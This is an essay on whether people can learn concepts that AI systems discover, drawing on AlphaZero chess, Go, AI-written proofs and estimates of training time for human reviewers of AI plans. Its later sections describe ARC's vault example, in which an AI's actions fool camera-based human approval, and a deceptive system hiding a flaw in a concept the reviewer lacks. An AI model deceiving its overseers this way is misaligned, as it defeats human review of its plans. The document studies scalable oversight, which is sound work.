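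To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that its search had explored. If AlphaZero chose a plan because it gives White's pieces more room, for example, the score for that concept should be higher at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. They looked for the simplest weights that met this condition:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

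Here $v$ is the list of weights, and $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers at step $t$ of the chosen line and the rejected line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so the chosen line must score higher by some margin. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

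Suppose the network produced only three numbers for each line: 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for the chosen line, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the first number is enough to tell the two lines apart.

Schut and colleagues first tried the approach on concepts that chess players already have names for. The weights ranked 99 percent of unseen examples correctly for simple concepts, such as the presence of a particular piece, and 76 percent for the concepts built into Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

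They then searched for new concepts, using only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Most of the candidates failed one of two tests. The first was whether another network could learn the concept. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, on some examples of a concept and tested it on new ones. Before training, the student chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a few examples brought the student to a level that would have taken it 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of playing against itself.

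The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the basic patterns in its responses to each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests. The novelty test only compares how well a concept fits two collections of games, so passing it doesn't prove that no grandmaster had ever had the idea.

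### Four grandmasters

The human learners were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, each chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the main continuations from its search. They got no verbal description of the concept and had to work out what the four solutions had in common. In the third phase, they chose moves in four new puzzles for each concept. Counting the repeats, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

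The percentages that Schut and colleagues report fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the other:

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| All four | 25% (13 of 52) | 46% (24 of 52) |

All four players improved, but the chance of that would be 1 in 16 even if none had learned anything and each had been as likely to do better as worse. The overall rise was 21 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 39. That interval is too narrow because it treats the puzzles as unrelated, although they came in groups of four on the same concept. Five of the 11 extra correct answers came from the player who had started with none. A player who scores 0 out of 12 has probably been unlucky,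 so some of that improvement was likely even without learning.

The grandmasters saw only four solved puzzles per concept, about half the practice that students in online courses typically needed for one small skill. They had a fixed amount of time, and Schut and colleagues suggest that they might have gained deeper insights with unlimited time.

### One concept learned and one missed

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third. These puzzles tested a concept that involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The resulting position differed only in that Black's pawn had advanced, which would leave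 Black's king less safe after castling.

That small difference matters in one continuation, where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better if the pawn has advanced but is losing if it hasn't. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". In the third phase, the same player found a bishop move that kept an enemy rook passive, and another that stopped a pawn advance while bringing more pieces into play. Both moves fit the concept, though two right answers could be partly luck.

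Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In a first-phase puzzle, a grandmaster chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero and understood the general plan, but missed a quiet queen move that was part of it. In the third phase, AlphaZero advanced a pawn at the edge of the board. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed after that reply, and White can keep pushing the pawn to break up Black's position.

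Schut and colleagues conclude that this player did not learn the concept. The player's first-phase answer had counted as correct even though it left out part of the plan, so a correct move doesn't prove that someone understands the reason for it.

### Concepts or calculation

Schut and colleagues used a control when teaching neural networks, but they had no control group of players. The players may have improved because the third-phase puzzles were easier or because they had got used to the task. They could also have learned AlphaZero's general style of play rather than the specific concepts. After studying a dozen solutions that went against ordinary principles, a grandmaster could score better just by choosing the less natural of two candidate moves. The researchers could have tested this by having a second group study AlphaZero's solutions for different concepts.

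Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct may understate how much the players noticed, because they often mentioned that move in their comments but chose another. The best move for AlphaZero may also be the wrong choice for a person. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will find the best reply, and it doesn't get tired. Human players often simplify a winning position to reduce the chance of a mistake, and a grandmaster may sensibly turn down a move because the follow-up is too hard to play.

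No later test checked whether the players remembered the concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), calls the human study preliminary and small, and presents it as a proof of concept.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, questions whether the grandmasters lacked any concepts. Good players often know an idea and see that it might apply, but miss a critical move several turns later. In the bishop puzzle, for example, provoking a pawn into advancing is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The hard part is seeing that the pawn's position matters at the end of a long line that includes a queen sacrifice.

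This objection explains the low first scores better than the improvement, since seeing a few solutions shouldn't make anyone calculate more accurately. But the solutions may have shown the players which lines were worth calculating, without teaching them a new concept. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting players use a computer to check any line they thought of. If they still missed AlphaZero's moves, the cause would more likely be a missing idea than weak calculation.

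Schut and colleagues speculatively offer another explanation. Chess players learn principles such as controlling the centre, developing their pieces and getting the king to safety, and these principles influence which ideas they consider in a position. AlphaZero never learned them, and it gives less importance to material and switches more readily between sides of the board. On this account, the grandmasters' principles hindered them, much as the everyday idea of force hinders physics students. This would explain why players mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, although the need to play safe could also explain that.

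### What Go professionals learned

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In February 2017, Leela became the first program of this kind that anyone could use, and professionals began to train heavily with such programs. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019 to find out whether this training made them better players.

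Researchers used a Go program to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's best move. Before Leela's release, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer serious errors per game, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. The drop from their worst mistake in a game also shrank, by four to seven points.

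Professionals can't normally consult a program during a tournament game, so this improvement must have come from what they remembered or understood. Choi and colleagues distinguish a tool that helps someone do a task, as the AI assistant did for the programmers learning Trio, from one that teaches them to do it better. They also found that better moves led to more wins, so the players had not just learned to imitate the program's style.

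The later games cover almost three years, from Leela's release to the end of 2019. The 30 percent is an average for that period, so it doesn't show how long any one player took to improve. Other changes in professional Go during those years could also have contributed. Younger players improved more than older ones, perhaps because they used the programs more, but they may have been improving faster anyway.

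The study also covers only part of each game. The 750,990 moves came from 25,033 games, exactly 30 moves per game, and a professional game often lasts more than 200. Among these moves, the improvement was greatest early in the game. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have more to learn from AI at this stage because it is more uncertain. But the same opening positions also recur often, so players can memorise the program's moves.

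In 2026, critics within the Go community argued that memorisation explains the whole improvement in professionals' play. They interpreted the game records as showing that professionals play better only for about the first 60 moves, after which they can no longer follow memorised sequences. If the critics are right, top players may be copying moves they couldn't explain.

This pattern is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. Opening ideas may be the part of the program's knowledge that people find easiest to understand, while later stages depend more on calculation. Game records can't show whether a player understood a move or memorised it, because the move is the same either way. An experimenter could test this by changing a familiar opening slightly, so that the program's usual move became a mistake, and seeing which professionals noticed.

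Training with a Go program can also make players overestimate what they have learned. The program gives a move and an estimated chance of winning, but no reason for the move. After seeing a strong move, an experienced player can usually think of a reason for it, and the move starts to look obvious. Explaining a move this way is much easier than finding it in a new position.

### Old parts and a new idea in 3SUM

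A proof gives specialists more to learn from than a move in Go does, because it comes with reasons. A computer can also check a proof once it has been translated into a formal language such as Lean. A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't show which of the proof's many steps contains the new idea, or where else that idea might be useful.

In autumn 2026, specialists had to catch up with several AI-written results in quick succession. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers. Another concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points using the standard method. Nobody had found a lower exponent for either problem in decades, so computer scientists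 widely assumed that none existed and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement would save only about 1 percent of the steps, and the method has so much fixed overhead that it may be impractical, but the result refutes the assumption that the exponents could not be lowered below 2 and 3.

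An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography. Claude developed the algorithm instead, without any human input during the session. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and their paper is dated 5 October, so they had between five days and five weeks to understand the algorithm and write about it.

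Most of the new algorithm's parts were more than 40 years old. Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry. One such method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, repeatedly splits the calculation into a tree of smaller ones. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a needed entry. This saves work because many of the needed entries share branches, due to an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

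Alman and Vassilevska Williams were unusually well prepared to understand this because they had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. They still needed to learn that Schönhage's identity would work and why. Another computer scientist might first have had to study Coppersmith's method and the links between the problems, which could take much longer than learning the new idea.

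They also simplified the algorithm and replaced one of Claude's steps with results that specialists already knew. They then developed a version that can answer questions about individual entries after some preparation, and used it to refute parts of three other conjectures. Applying an idea to problems outside the original proof is good evidence of understanding it. But Claude helped them with the writing, figures and mathematical details, so the paper doesn't show how far they would have got alone.

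Anthropic checked the main results in Lean only after they had finished writing the human explanation, so their understanding can't have come from the check.

Karingula and Lovett (2026) soon gave a simpler explanation in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, dated 14 October. They reduced the central step to one rule. Each wanted entry is the sum of six products from a shared collection, minus one product of its own. The shared collection can be much smaller than the number of entries because each product in it is used in many of them. The paper's exponents are weaker, but the rule makes it easier to see where the saving comes from.

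Karingula and Lovett produced this explanation with AI help nine days after the date of the original paper. A large group of AI agents searched for possible simplifications, and the two developed the proof further with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They directed the work and evaluated the arguments. The nine days are therefore good evidence of how fast experts working with AI can produce a clearer explanation, but weaker evidence of how fast people learn.

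### Rebuilding the faster matrix multiplication

Outside specialists had a harder task with OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps by the method taught in school. Decades of research had reduced the exponent to 2.371177, and OpenAI's proof lowered it to 2.25. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites OpenAI's preprint, whose identifier gives the date as 2 October.

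According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released that month, the argument is only 13 pages long and non-constructive, meaning it proves that fast methods exist without building one. A reader could therefore check every line and still not know how to multiply two tables in the number of steps proved possible.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, closed this gap on 30 October, four weeks after the date of OpenAI's preprint. His construction starts with polynomials, which are sums such as $3 + 2z + 5z^2$. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial, $A$, by each of the polynomials $P_1, P_2, \ldots, P_{c+1}$. That would normally take $c+1$ multiplications. Pass multiplies $A$ by the $c$ differences $P_j - zP_{j+1}$ instead, shifts the results by different amounts and adds them up. Almost everything cancels:

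$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1}A\,(P_j - zP_{j+1}) = AP_1 - z^cAP_{c+1}$$

If $c$ is large enough, the two remaining products don't overlap, so $AP_1$ can be read off and the other products recovered one after another. This gives $c+1$ products for the work of $c$. But the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, and the extra work of multiplying them cancels the saving.

The useful discovery is that the two remaining products have an empty gap between them. Pass generalised a step from OpenAI's proof to fit part of another product into this gap without making the inputs any longer. The $c$ multiplications now give $c+2$ results. Repeating the trick in many variables, and then applying it to all three dimensions of a matrix product, brings the exponent as close as one likes to:

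$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{\log\left(1 + \frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

The 2 in this formula comes from the two extra results, and the 3 reflects the cost of longer inputs. As $c$ grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and 3/2 times 3/2 is 9/4:

| Value of $c$ | Exponent |
|---|---:|
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 |

Even $c = 10$ beats the previous record. Someone who has followed this argument can explain where 9/4 comes from and predict what happens when $c$ changes, which they couldn't do from a successful Lean check alone. The method is still useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous.

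Two other groups rebuilt the proof. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) appeared on 22 October, 20 days after the date of OpenAI's preprint. It explains the proof and extends OpenAI's result from complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) followed on 9 November with a simplified version that also covers every field and avoids some of the abstract theory in the original.

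Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the ingredients in their version of the proof could give an exponent below 9/4 under their rules for combining them. This required them to understand what each ingredient contributes and consider every way of combining them. The result is probably the clearest sign in these papers that people understood an AI system's method well enough to know its limits.

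The dates put only a loose upper limit on how long this took. The preprint is dated Friday 2 October, which left 14 full working days through 22 October, or 112 hours per person at eight hours a day. In that time the authors would have had to understand the proof, extend it, find its limits and write a paper. They may have worked longer days or started later, and the dates don't show how much help they had from AI. Understanding the main idea probably took only part of the time.

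These specialists also chose the problem, and only those who succeeded had a paper to publish. Others may have spent the same three weeks on the proof and given up. The papers show that some well-prepared experts can understand a new AI-written proof within weeks, but not how long a typical mathematician would need.

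## How long it would take to prepare a reviewer of an AI plan

The specialists who rebuilt OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof needed only a few weeks, but they already knew the field and could check every step. A reviewer of an AI system's plan to redesign a country's power grid might have neither advantage. No experiment has measured how long preparing that reviewer would take, so an estimate has to start from cases that researchers have measured.

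### The cases side by side

| Learners | Starting level | Time | Teacher | Test and result | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess masters in Argentina | Beginners | 3,000 to 23,000 hours | Practice, alone and with others | Reached master level | Wins and losses |
| Best Berlin violinists | Children of about eight | Over 10,000 hours by age 20 | Individual teachers | Professors thought they could become soloists | Expert judgement |
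| Novices sexing chicks | No experience | About 1 minute | One page of text | 84% of photographs right; professionals 72% | Known sex of each chick |
| Medical students reading heart tracings | Third year | 88 minutes | Software | 86% of new tracings right; emergency residents 76% | Known diagnoses |
| Physics students | Everyday idea of force | A course of about 100 hours | Lecturers | Made 23% to 48% of the possible improvement | Established theory |
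| Bloom's tutored pupils | New to the topic | Three weeks | Human tutors | Two standard deviations above ordinary classes | Answer key |
| Adults practising for the GRE | Knew most of the mathematics | 1 hour | AI tutors | Improved by 6 points more than untutored adults | Answer key |
| Air Force technicians (SHERLOCK) | Over two years' experience | 20 hours | Software | 79 points for fault-finding; senior technicians 82 | Experts |
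| Navy recruits (Digital Tutor) | No IT experience | 640 hours | Software and instructors | 132 points for troubleshooting; fleet technicians 70 | Experts, and whether the repair worked |
| Army captains | Serving officers | 1 hour of writing, plus videos and discussion | Instructor | Listed 65% of experts' considerations, up from 39% | Expert panel only |
| Chess grandmasters | World class | 36 to 48 puzzles | AlphaZero's moves | 46% of new puzzles right, up from 25% | AlphaZero only |
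| Matrix multiplication specialists | Researchers in the field | Up to 112 hours each | OpenAI's written proof | Extended the proof and found its limits | Logic |

The tests differ too much to rank the cases by speed, and the times don't include the learners' earlier training. The grandmasters, for example, had spent thousands of hours on chess before they saw the few dozen puzzles.

In most of the fast cases, somebody already understood the idea and could supply the correct answers. The learners had the background they needed and worked on examples that required the idea, and the test resembled the training. Most also found out quickly when they were wrong. The chick sexers had no feedback, but their rule was simple enough to apply without it.

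Learning suffered where one of these conditions was missing. Physics students could solve textbook problems without using the concept of force, and the Digital Tutor's security lessons were not based on a skilled tutor's teaching. A reviewer of a new kind of plan could lack several of these conditions at once. Perhaps nobody else understands the idea, and its results may not arrive for years.

### When to trust a reviewer's intuition

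A trained reviewer will sometimes feel that a plan is wrong before they can say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when such feelings should be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein, who later developed ShadowBox, had studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

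Simon's work on chess treated skilled intuition as the recognition of familiar cues. Such intuition can work only if the same cues tend to come before the same outcomes, and if people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

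Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were relying on, some of which had not yet appeared in medical or nursing publications. The researchers used these signs to write a training programme for new nurses.

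Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. If they are right, lessons would not have helped Tetlock's experts and would not help a reviewer judge the parts of a plan that depend on similar forecasts.

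An environment can also be regular but hard to learn from. Kahneman and Klein count both poker and warfare as regular, because good moves reliably improve the odds, even if they sometimes fail. But a poker player sees the results of many hands in an evening, while a general may fight only a few battles in a career.

Sometimes feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer could have a milder version of this problem, because the plans she rejects are never carried out. Suppose she rejects 40 plans out of 100, and 30 of those 40 would have worked. If most of the 60 she approves succeed, her record will look excellent, and she will never learn that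 she was wrong about the 30.

Skill at one part of a job can also create false confidence about another. Auditors may be good at checking sums owed to a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones. Similarly, a reviewer who had learned to judge the first month of a plan might feel equally sure about its tenth year.

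Confidence is a poor guide because it often depends on how well information fits together rather than how good it is. This is a particular danger with AI-written plans, which can be fluent and consistent even when they are wrong.

These limits apply mainly to intuition. A reviewer can also check calculations, run simulations and follow an argument step by step, as the mathematicians did with the AI-written proofs. Another option is Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down reasons why. People think of more objections when they treat the failure as certain. But they can list only the failures they can imagine, so the exercise doesn't replace missing concepts.

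Statistics can sometimes replace judgement. Simple formulas predicted outcomes better than professionals in about half of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, and professionals did better in only eight. But a formula needs many similar cases with known results, which don't exist for a really new plan.

### A simple estimate

Suppose that a reviewer can learn everything a plan requires, and that somebody has already prepared the lessons. The teaching time is then:

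$$\text{teaching time} = \text{missing concepts} \times \text{hours per concept}$$

The Digital Tutor taught 500 core ideas in 640 hours, or about 1.3 hours per concept. At that rate, a reviewer who lacked 5 concepts would need about a day to learn them. Learning 200 would take 260 hours, or six to seven weeks of full-time study, and learning 2,000 would take 2,600 hours, well over a year. These examples are illustrative, because nobody has counted the concepts in an AI system's plan.

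The count of concepts must include prerequisites. If a plan uses five unfamiliar concepts and each depends on three different ones that the reviewer also lacks, she has to learn 20 concepts, which takes 26 hours. If all five depend on the same three, she has to learn only eight, which takes about ten hours.

The other assumptions can change the result just as much:

| | 5 concepts | 200 concepts | 2,000 concepts |
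|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 hours per concept | 6.5 hours | 260 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 1.0 to 2.3 hours per concept | 5–12 hours | 200–460 hours | 2,000–4,600 hours |
| The reviewer already knows 80% of the concepts | 1.3 hours | 52 hours | 520 hours |
| One concept in five replaces a firm belief and takes 20 hours | 25 hours | 1,008 hours | 10,080 hours |
| Time to build the course beforehand | 11 days | 14 months | 12 years |
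| Ten minutes' revision of each concept every month | 50 minutes a month | 33 hours a month | 333 hours a month |

Choosing a specialist saves the most time. If she already knows 80 percent of the concepts, she needs about six and a half days of study instead of six and a half weeks. Assuming that she will also learn faster would partly double-count her prior knowledge, because Fletcher and Morrison attribute much of the difference in learning speed to it.

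A specialist may also have more to unlearn. The figure of 20 hours to replace a belief is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high, since physics students often keep their old idea of force through a whole course. If one concept in five requires replacing a belief, those concepts take up about four fifths of the teaching time.

Preparing the lessons could take much longer than teaching them. Lepper and Newkirk say that Acuitus took three years to develop its 500-idea curriculum. At that pace, lessons on 200 concepts would take 14 months to build, but less than seven weeks to study. Language models should shorten the preparation considerably, but nobody has measured by how much for material like this.

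The last row is for a reviewer who needs to revise each concept for ten minutes a month to avoid forgetting it. Maintaining 200 concepts would then take most of a working week every month, and 2,000 would take about twice the working hours in a month. Revision should take less time than this in practice, because later concepts give practice in earlier ones and the gaps between revisions can grow. Still, one person can keep only a limited number of rarely used concepts ready for use.

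A company could divide the work among ten reviewers, who could each learn 200 concepts in under seven weeks and cover 2,000 between them. But some flaws can be found only by combining two concepts, which different reviewers might have learned. Keeping each reviewer in one field would help more if the plans in that field share many concepts. After a reviewer has learned the first 200, a new plan might add only five, and the reviewer could be ready in a day.

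The rate of 1.3 hours per idea is probably too low for ideas that nobody has taught before. The mathematicians who extended OpenAI's proof spent 112 hours, including their own research and writing. If they were missing ten ideas, they spent up to 11 hours learning each one. They had no course and no teacher who already understood the proof.

### Whether human understanding can keep up

The estimate assumes that every missing concept can be taught in a lesson. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, gave a reason to doubt this in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report is about how people could find out what an AI system knows when they can't check its answers themselves.

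In ARC's main example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. One sequence might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The system's predictions would take the swap into account, but people watching the video would think the diamond was still there and approve the actions.

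The vault's owners could add a "reporter" to the system and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translated the system's knowledge into plain language would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicted what a person would believe. The two would give different answers only when people were wrong, which is when the owners need an accurate reporter.

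One remedy ARC considers is similar to training a reviewer. AI assistants help people do science faster and learn new things about the world. People can then recognise tricks that would once have fooled them, and use those cases to train the reporter. ARC assumes, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work as well as they can.

Its counterexample is that people may still understand less than the AI system does. Training a system means making a vast number of small adjustments that improve its predictions, and these need not produce ideas that people can follow. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that uses only a little more computing power than the original system. With so little extra, the assistants might not be able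 to teach people everything the system has learned. A trick that depended on something they hadn't taught would then fool both the people and the reporter.

Some evidence suggests that people can get useful results before they can explain them. Semafor reported in July 2026 that drugs about to reach the market had come from brute-force analysis of huge datasets rather than from elegant hypotheses. Regulators can still judge such a drug, because a clinical trial can show that it works even if nobody knows why, but there is no equivalent trial for a plan that a country can carry out only once.

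ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects a method once it finds a plausible way the method could fail. The counterexample therefore shows that AI teaching may not always be enough. It doesn't show how often teaching would fail, and ARC doesn't predict that human understanding will fall behind.

ARC also points out that understanding a finished model could be much quicker than discovering it. If aliens gave us the computer code that runs our universe, we might understand it within a few years, even if working it out ourselves would have taken tens of thousands. The matrix multiplication result partly fits this pattern, because mathematicians understood within weeks a method that decades of research had not found.

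However, a model that predicts well might contain nothing that corresponds to a familiar idea such as "diamond". A person could then study the model without learning how to answer the question that matters. In this case, the hours per concept in the estimate have no known upper limit.

### Models that teach their own concepts

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want language models to teach people the models' own concepts through conversation. A model would work out what the user knows and finds confusing, tailor its explanations to that, and offer help before the user knew what to ask. They call this "agentic interpretability", in contrast to methods where researchers inspect a model's internal workings.

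Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, in which the grandmasters had to infer each concept from a few solved puzzles. In the new proposal, a conversational chess program might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then design puzzles just beyond what the player could manage alone and answer questions about them. It would test the player by asking whether the concept applies in new positions.

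The proposal answers part of ARC's objection. A tutor that adapts to its pupil wastes less time and can build a new concept from ideas the pupil already has. Some knowledge that looks impossible to explain may only have been explained badly. But the paper sets out a position with imagined examples and reports no trial on users, so it gives no figure for hours per concept.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior, so a fluent lesson might describe something other than the concept behind a plan. They also note that conversations vary so much between users that controlled comparisons are hard. They suggest using language models in place of learners during development, with real people as the final test. This calls for caution, because in the fault-finding experiment by Ai and colleagues, AI judges gave high ratings to explanations that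 did not measurably help human learners.

A more serious limit is that the method needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say it may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive their users. A reviewer taught by such a model might learn only what made the plan look good. As a check, Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model while altering its internal workings, and looking for contradictions between its explanations and its behaviour.

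ARC and Kim's group set different standards, so they disagree less than they appear to. ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case. Kim's group wants people to learn as much as they can while models are mostly cooperative, and accepts that the method may miss some important behaviour. A company could use conversational teaching to prepare its reviewers, but it would need other evidence before treating their approval as proof that a plan was safe.

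### What people learn by working with AI

Reviewers might also learn on the job by judging an AI system's proposals. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies in which people made decisions with AI help. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspect that the participants never had a fair chance to learn.

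They re-examined the studies and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. A typical study consisted of one session of 30 cases with no practice. Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without this feedback:

| What participants received | Results combined | Joint performance against the better of human or AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 standard deviations |
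| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 standard deviations |

Explanations may have made wrong advice more persuasive when participants got no feedback, which could show them when an explanation was worth believing. The positive figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48, while the negative figure's interval is entirely below zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

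Better joint performance doesn't prove that people learned the AI's concepts. In three studies with detailed records, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful information about its reliability. A reviewer could do the same without understanding the plans. That may work for routine plans, but it gives no protection when a normally reliable AI gets an unusual plan wrong.

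Berger and colleagues also warn that feedback helps much less when it is late or unreliable, the same obstacle Kahneman and Klein describe. Practising on old plans with known results would avoid the delay, but it would help reviewers only with patterns that new plans share with old ones.

### Whether judging a plan takes less knowledge than making one

People can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced. Kahneman and Klein note that Garry Kasparov saw patterns other grandmasters missed, but weaker players could see he was right once someone led them through the idea. They give a simpler example from a creativity test, in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" as soon as they hear it.

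If judging is generally this much easier, a reviewer needs only some of the concepts that went into a plan and doesn't have to know how the AI system found its solution or why it dropped the alternatives. There is also some evidence that people can judge beyond their own knowledge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), people answered difficult questions better with a language-model assistant.

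In the chess and word examples, the answer is easy to confirm once someone sees it. This may not be true of plans. A plan can look just as convincing and still contain a hidden flaw, which an honest guide to its strengths may not reveal.

ARC's report gives an example in which judging a plan is harder than making one. Suppose a camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. Someone planning to tamper with the camera needs only one, say number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will find nothing wrong. The observer would understand the trick at once if the planner explained it, but otherwise may have to consider all 100 weaknesses.

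Approving a plan takes more knowledge than rejecting it, since one serious flaw is enough for a rejection. A reviewer who knows 190 of the 200 concepts in a plan lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw 5 percent of the time, if the flaw is equally likely to involve any one of them. The figure rises to about 10 percent if spotting the flaw requires two concepts, and to about 23 percent if it requires five. A deceptive system could choose a flaw that involves one of the ten concepts she doesn't know, and she would miss it every time.

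A reviewer doesn't need technical knowledge to judge whether people would want a plan's intended result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. It also suggests that human judges may remain useful on particular problems where AI does unexpectedly badly, even in fields where AI is better overall. If the system's confidence reliably identified such cases, reviewers could learn only the concepts those problems require.

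An honest reporter of the kind ARC hopes for would shorten the training further. The vault's owner can understand that the diamond is gone without understanding transistors. If the reporter could truthfully describe a plan's results in familiar terms, the owner might need only a few new concepts to judge the plan. ARC offered no complete method for building such a reporter, so a reviewer can't yet rely on one to avoid learning the other concepts.

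Until someone builds such a reporter, a company can reduce what a reviewer must know by asking for approval one stage at a time. A plan that uses 200 concepts might need only 20 for its first stage, and teaching those would take 26 hours. The reviewer would then see the results of that stage before deciding on the next. But if nobody can undo the first stage, she has to understand its later consequences before approving it, and the 20 concepts may not be enough.
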